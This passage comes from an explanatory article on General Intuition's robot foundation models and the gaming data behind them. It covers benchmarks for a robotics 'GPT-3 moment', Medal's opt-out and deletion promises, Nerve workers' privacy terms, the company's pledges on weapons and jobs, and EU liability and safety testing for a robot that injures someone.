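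Others decline to name a date or reject the idea. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, would not say when a system based on π0.7 might be ready for real use, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. Xavier Chi of the robotics company Mbodi does not expect such a moment. Falkoff predicted in 2025 that the new methods would spread gradually and coexist with classical robotics for some time. He also has a financial interest, since his firm has invested in companies that sell more specialised robot software. His prediction has held up fairly well on deployment, but models that learn a task from one video have arrived sooner than his account suggested.

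### What would show that the moment had come?

The clearest test is Wang's, which requires robots to complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. A robot that barely met this standard and failed every task in the other settings would succeed in about 64% of all attempts, so the test is better for identifying a GPT-3 event than a product people can rely on. It also doesn't specify who picks the tasks, so a company can pass early by choosing easy ones.

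In a fairer test, an outside team would choose 100 everyday tasks and ten workplaces or homes after the developer finished training the model. Each robot would get one instruction or demonstration per task and no fine-tuning, and at least one robot would be of a type missing from the training data. The team would publish every attempt. No developer has reported passing a test like this. A success rate of 80% would be strong evidence that robotics had its GPT-3.

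If de Witte's forecast is right, robot makers that adopt a shared base model should soon spend much less on recording their own data while their robots keep improving. Spirit AI still records its own data, using around 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment in homes and factories.

A ChatGPT moment requires a product that the public can get. General Intuition has a waitlist, and Skild released S1 without weights, an API or a paper (van Weelie, 2026, *Skild AI launches S1*). Paxton thinks a GPT moment is essentially when people without a robotics background can use a robot to solve their own problems. For example, a shop owner might show a new robot how to restock the drinks fridge and find it still doing the job a month later, without having called the manufacturer. The comparison with ChatGPT would be fair if thousands of shops, workshops and clinics were using robots this way for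 tasks they had chosen themselves.

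## What promises and rules cover the players' data and the robots' use?

Medal may train AI models on the clips players upload, along with the actions and game events recorded in them. In a blog post about General Intuition, Medal tells players that the data belong to them and that opting out "will remove all of your past data". The opt-out switch covers both the desktop app and the website. Medal's help page *Opt-Out of AI Training*, updated in October 2026, explains where to find the switch but doesn't mention past data.

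Neither page states whether the switch is on by default, but the wording suggests it is. The help page explains only how to turn it off, and the blog post describes Medal's staff as happy to leave it on. According to Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*, Medal's privacy policy allows clips, metadata and derived data to be shared for model training, and users can opt out of sharing personal information with third parties.

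The default matters because most people never change a setting. If 5% of Medal's 17 million monthly users changed this one, about 16 million people would supply data with the setting on by default, and 850,000 with it off by default. Other gaming services differ in their defaults. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reports that Twitch trains Amazon's models on streams unless the streamer opts out. Insights Gaming's *Privacy Policy* limits training to footage from users who opt in, and those users earn points towards gift cards.

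Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent. A company that uses one needs another legal basis for handling the data, usually its "legitimate interests", and players can then object. Sacra calls General Intuition's data advantage partly a "permissions advantage", because stricter rules or warier players could shrink the dataset even if no rival builds a better model.

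### What the labels record

Medal says the actions are descriptions such as "player moved forward" rather than raw key presses, but The Robot Report says the labels record exactly which button a player presses and when. De Witte discussed the data on a TechCrunch podcast in July. Recall's *Why this CEO thinks video games make better training data* (2026), a machine-written summary of the episode, contrasts the company's "ground truth" data with actions inferred from video.

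These descriptions can all be true. If the software maps the space bar to "jump" in a game, then "jump at 12.35 seconds" is as useful for training as "space bar at 12.35 seconds". It is still ground truth, because the software recorded the action instead of inferring it.

The translation mainly protects what people type. In a technical post, Medal shows a 15-second clip in which a player logs in to RuneScape, and the app ignores the six seconds of typing. But Medal also explains there that the keyboard and controller overlays, which show the player's inputs on screen, become part of the video. Anyone who has such a clip can read the inputs from the picture, which is how NitroGen's developers got their labels. Medal lists controller overlays among the data its models use.

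It is unclear how precisely Medal times the actions, whether it records how long a player holds a key, and whether it collects actions from players who leave the overlay off. These details determine how close the labels come to a full record of the controls.

### Can a player take a clip back?

Medal can delete a clip from its servers, but removing the clip's effect from a trained model is much harder. Removal would be easy if the model were just the average of four players' turns. For turns of 80, 90, 100 and 130 degrees, the average is 100. If the last player opts out, the new average is (4 × 100 − 130) / 3 = 90, as if that player had never taken part.

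Neural networks have no such shortcut. Each training step changes the parameters θ according to the clips it uses:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t; clips at step t)

Here η is the step size and L is the loss. If one clip had been missing at step 1,000, every later step would have started from slightly different parameters and made a slightly different change. Subtracting the clip's contribution at the end therefore doesn't produce the model that training without the clip would have produced.

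The reliable way to remove a clip's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each player who leaves. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into 100 equal parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. But each model then learns from only 1% of the data, so a company that relies on scale would lose the benefit of its large dataset.

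Medal's promise probably means it will remove the clips from the dataset and leave them out of future training. The blog post doesn't mention retraining existing models. One clip among billions should have almost no effect on how a robot moves, so for most players removal is a matter of principle. According to Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)*, a player who wants all personal data deleted may have to give up their account, and Medal may still keep some data for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons.

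Regulators can enforce such promises. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them.

### The publishers' share

Medal tells players that they own their data, but a clip also contains a publisher's artwork, characters and music. A player can agree to the use of their own actions and voice, but can't license Epic's cars and stadiums to an AI company.

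Rocket Science, the dataset behind MIRA, is the clearest public example of a publisher's terms. Kyutai distributes the recordings with Epic's permission under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, bars commercial use and makes people share adapted versions under the same licence. Commercial use of Rocket League content needs separate permission from Epic. Only bots played, so Epic could approve the project without involving players' data.

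That permission doesn't cover the Rocket League clips on Medal or clips from thousands of other games. Without a licence, an AI developer has to rely on exceptions to copyright, such as fair use in the United States. The EU's exception for text and data mining lets rights holders opt out, so a large publisher could withhold its games from commercial training there.

De Witte told GamesBeat that the company predicts players' actions, not pixels or art, and doesn't compete with game developers. This may reassure publishers about what the action model produces, but the model must still be trained on footage of their games. The description also doesn't fit MIRA, which generates pictures of Rocket League, though with the approval of the game's owner.

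### Paid work on Nerve

People who work through Nerve, the company's paid data platform, give up more control than Medal's users. General Intuition's *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026) describes recording the game window and every input, including how long a worker holds each key. Nerve may also capture voice and text chat. It owns the recordings and keeps them indefinitely, even after a worker closes the account. A worker can ask the company to separate the recordings from their identity, but only where this doesn't reduce the recordings' value for training.

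This version is a draft from May 2026, and the company expected to change it substantially before launch. It limits the work to adults and requires them to prove their identity before withdrawing money. Workers can lose some or all of their pay after automated checks of their timing and play, and they then have 30 days to ask for a human review.

De Witte presents Nerve as a response to job losses. He told i-SCOOP that Medal's users belong to the generation most exposed to displacement by AI, and that he wants them to have a stake in what comes next. Workers can move up from labelling to teleoperation, which is probably more interesting. But their recordings help train robots that need no operator, so some of these jobs may not last long if General Intuition succeeds.

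### What the company says it won't do

General Intuition is a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, which leaves outsiders such as players and unemployed level designers with little power. GamesBeat, i-SCOOP and Medal all mention the company's status but don't quote the benefit in its charter. The status would mean more if the charter set specific limits that shareholders couldn't change without an independent body's consent.

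The company also promises not to develop technology that replaces game developers, designers or artists. Medal adds that it has no interest in building games, game engines or systems that generate artwork. But the promise is hard to check because "replace" can mean many things. Suppose six people at a studio write the rules for enemy behaviour, and the company's model lets the studio do the same work with two. The company could say that it sold a tool and the studio cut the jobs. Medal also suggests using agents to find bugs, which is work that game testers do now. The promise would be much stronger if the company's contracts with studios defined "replace", preferably in terms that the staff or their union could enforce.

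De Witte is firmer on weapons. According to i-SCOOP, he rules out lethal autonomy and any use of the company's agents to harm people, partly because he fears other countries would respond in kind. "We don't want to be an escalatory part of the system," he said. He welcomes their use in search and rescue, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the company's launch that rescue drones were one of its first two planned uses.

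The podcast is the best first-hand source for this position, and Recall's summary broadly matches i-SCOOP's account. The summary adds that democracies may need general capabilities for defence, which leaves more room for military customers than i-SCOOP suggests. It also describes using violent clips as negative examples, so that models learn to avoid what the clips show. However, it calls Medal "Metal" and names the wrong lead investor, so its other details may be unreliable.

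Training a model not to shoot wouldn't be enough to prevent military use. The model returns a command such as "turn left" or "press the button", and the customer's software decides what the command does. A customer could use the model only to steer a drone towards a person and leave the weapon to another program or a human operator.

Contracts and access controls therefore matter more than the model's training. General Intuition could publish a ban on such uses, require customers to apply it to their own buyers, and cut off those who break it. The ban is easier to enforce while the model runs through an API, because the company can inspect the images that customers send. If the company released the weights, it would lose most of that control.

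### Who pays when a robot hurts somebody?

Suppose a German company fine-tunes General Intuition's base model, installs it in a four-legged inspection robot and sells the robot under its own name in February 2027. In a warehouse, the robot turns and hits a visiting driver, who falls and breaks a wrist. Several EU rules apply, and they take effect on different dates.

| EU rules | When they apply | Who is mainly responsible here |
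|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | The German company, as manufacturer |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | General Intuition, if its model qualifies |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 in the original Act; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028 | The German company, if the robot's AI qualifies |
| New Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The German company, and possibly General Intuition |

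The Machinery Regulation requires the German company to assess the robot's risks and meet safety requirements before selling it, even if it buys the model from somebody else. The company needs an outside assessment if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping for people. It is debatable whether that phrase includes a model that no longer learns after the sale.

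A sensible manufacturer would avoid the question by adding a separate laser scanner that stops the robot whenever someone is too close, whatever the model does. The scanner would also protect people when the network fails or an API command arrives late.

The AI Act would probably add little in this case. Its high-risk rules for products wouldn't yet apply in February 2027 under either timetable, and EU lawmakers have also debated moving the AI requirements for machines into machinery law. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but General Intuition's action model may fall outside them. The Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as large models that generate language, or images or video from text, while this one generates control inputs. If the model did qualify, the company would have to document it for customers and publish a summary of its training data, which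 would also answer some of the questions about Medal's clips.

Product liability law matters most to the injured driver. The new directive treats software as a product, so the driver has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. The driver can claim against the German company, and also against General Intuition if its model was a defective component. If both are liable, the driver can recover the full amount from either one, and the companies can then argue over how to divide it. Their contract can shift the cost between them but can't take away the driver's claim.

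Liability depends on why the robot turned. If the base model often failed to notice people who were crouching, General Intuition would be exposed to liability. If the German company fine-tuned the model only in empty corridors, or left out the scanner, General Intuition could argue that its component was sound and the robot's design was at fault. If the warehouse had switched off the scanner, the driver could claim against the warehouse's operator under national law, though this wouldn't by itself release the manufacturer of a defective robot from liability.

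The cause may be hard to find, because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that contain what the base model learned. Investigators would need the camera images, the commands and the exact version of the model, and would probably want to run the original base model on the same images. The directive helps the driver by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

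### Testing for physical safety

Under this law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the parties would also argue about how the robot had been tested. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one test of whether AI models recognise physical danger. The test, ASIMOV, is a collection of risky situations based partly on hospital reports of real injuries. The researchers asked models to judge whether actions were acceptable and compared the answers with human judgements.

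The model's answers matched people's most often, in 84.3% of cases, when the researchers gave it written rules that another AI process had generated from real-world data. Rules written by people worked less well, as did having no rules. Even with the generated rules, its answers still differed from people's in about one case in six. That is a poor score for a model that has final control over a robot's movements, though it doesn't mean that one action in six would be unsafe, because ASIMOV contains many more dangerous situations than an ordinary working day.

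A good score wouldn't prove that a robot is safe either, since a model can correctly identify hot soup as dangerous and still make the robot spill it on somebody. A model that only takes images and returns actions can't answer such questions in words. Its developer has to test the robot near dummies first, then near people, and measure how often and how hard it hits them.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures somebody less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours of operation without a serious injury. A fleet of 300 robots working ten hours a day would take 100 days to reach that total. If the company replaced the base model on day 60, it couldn't simply count the earlier hours as evidence for the new model.
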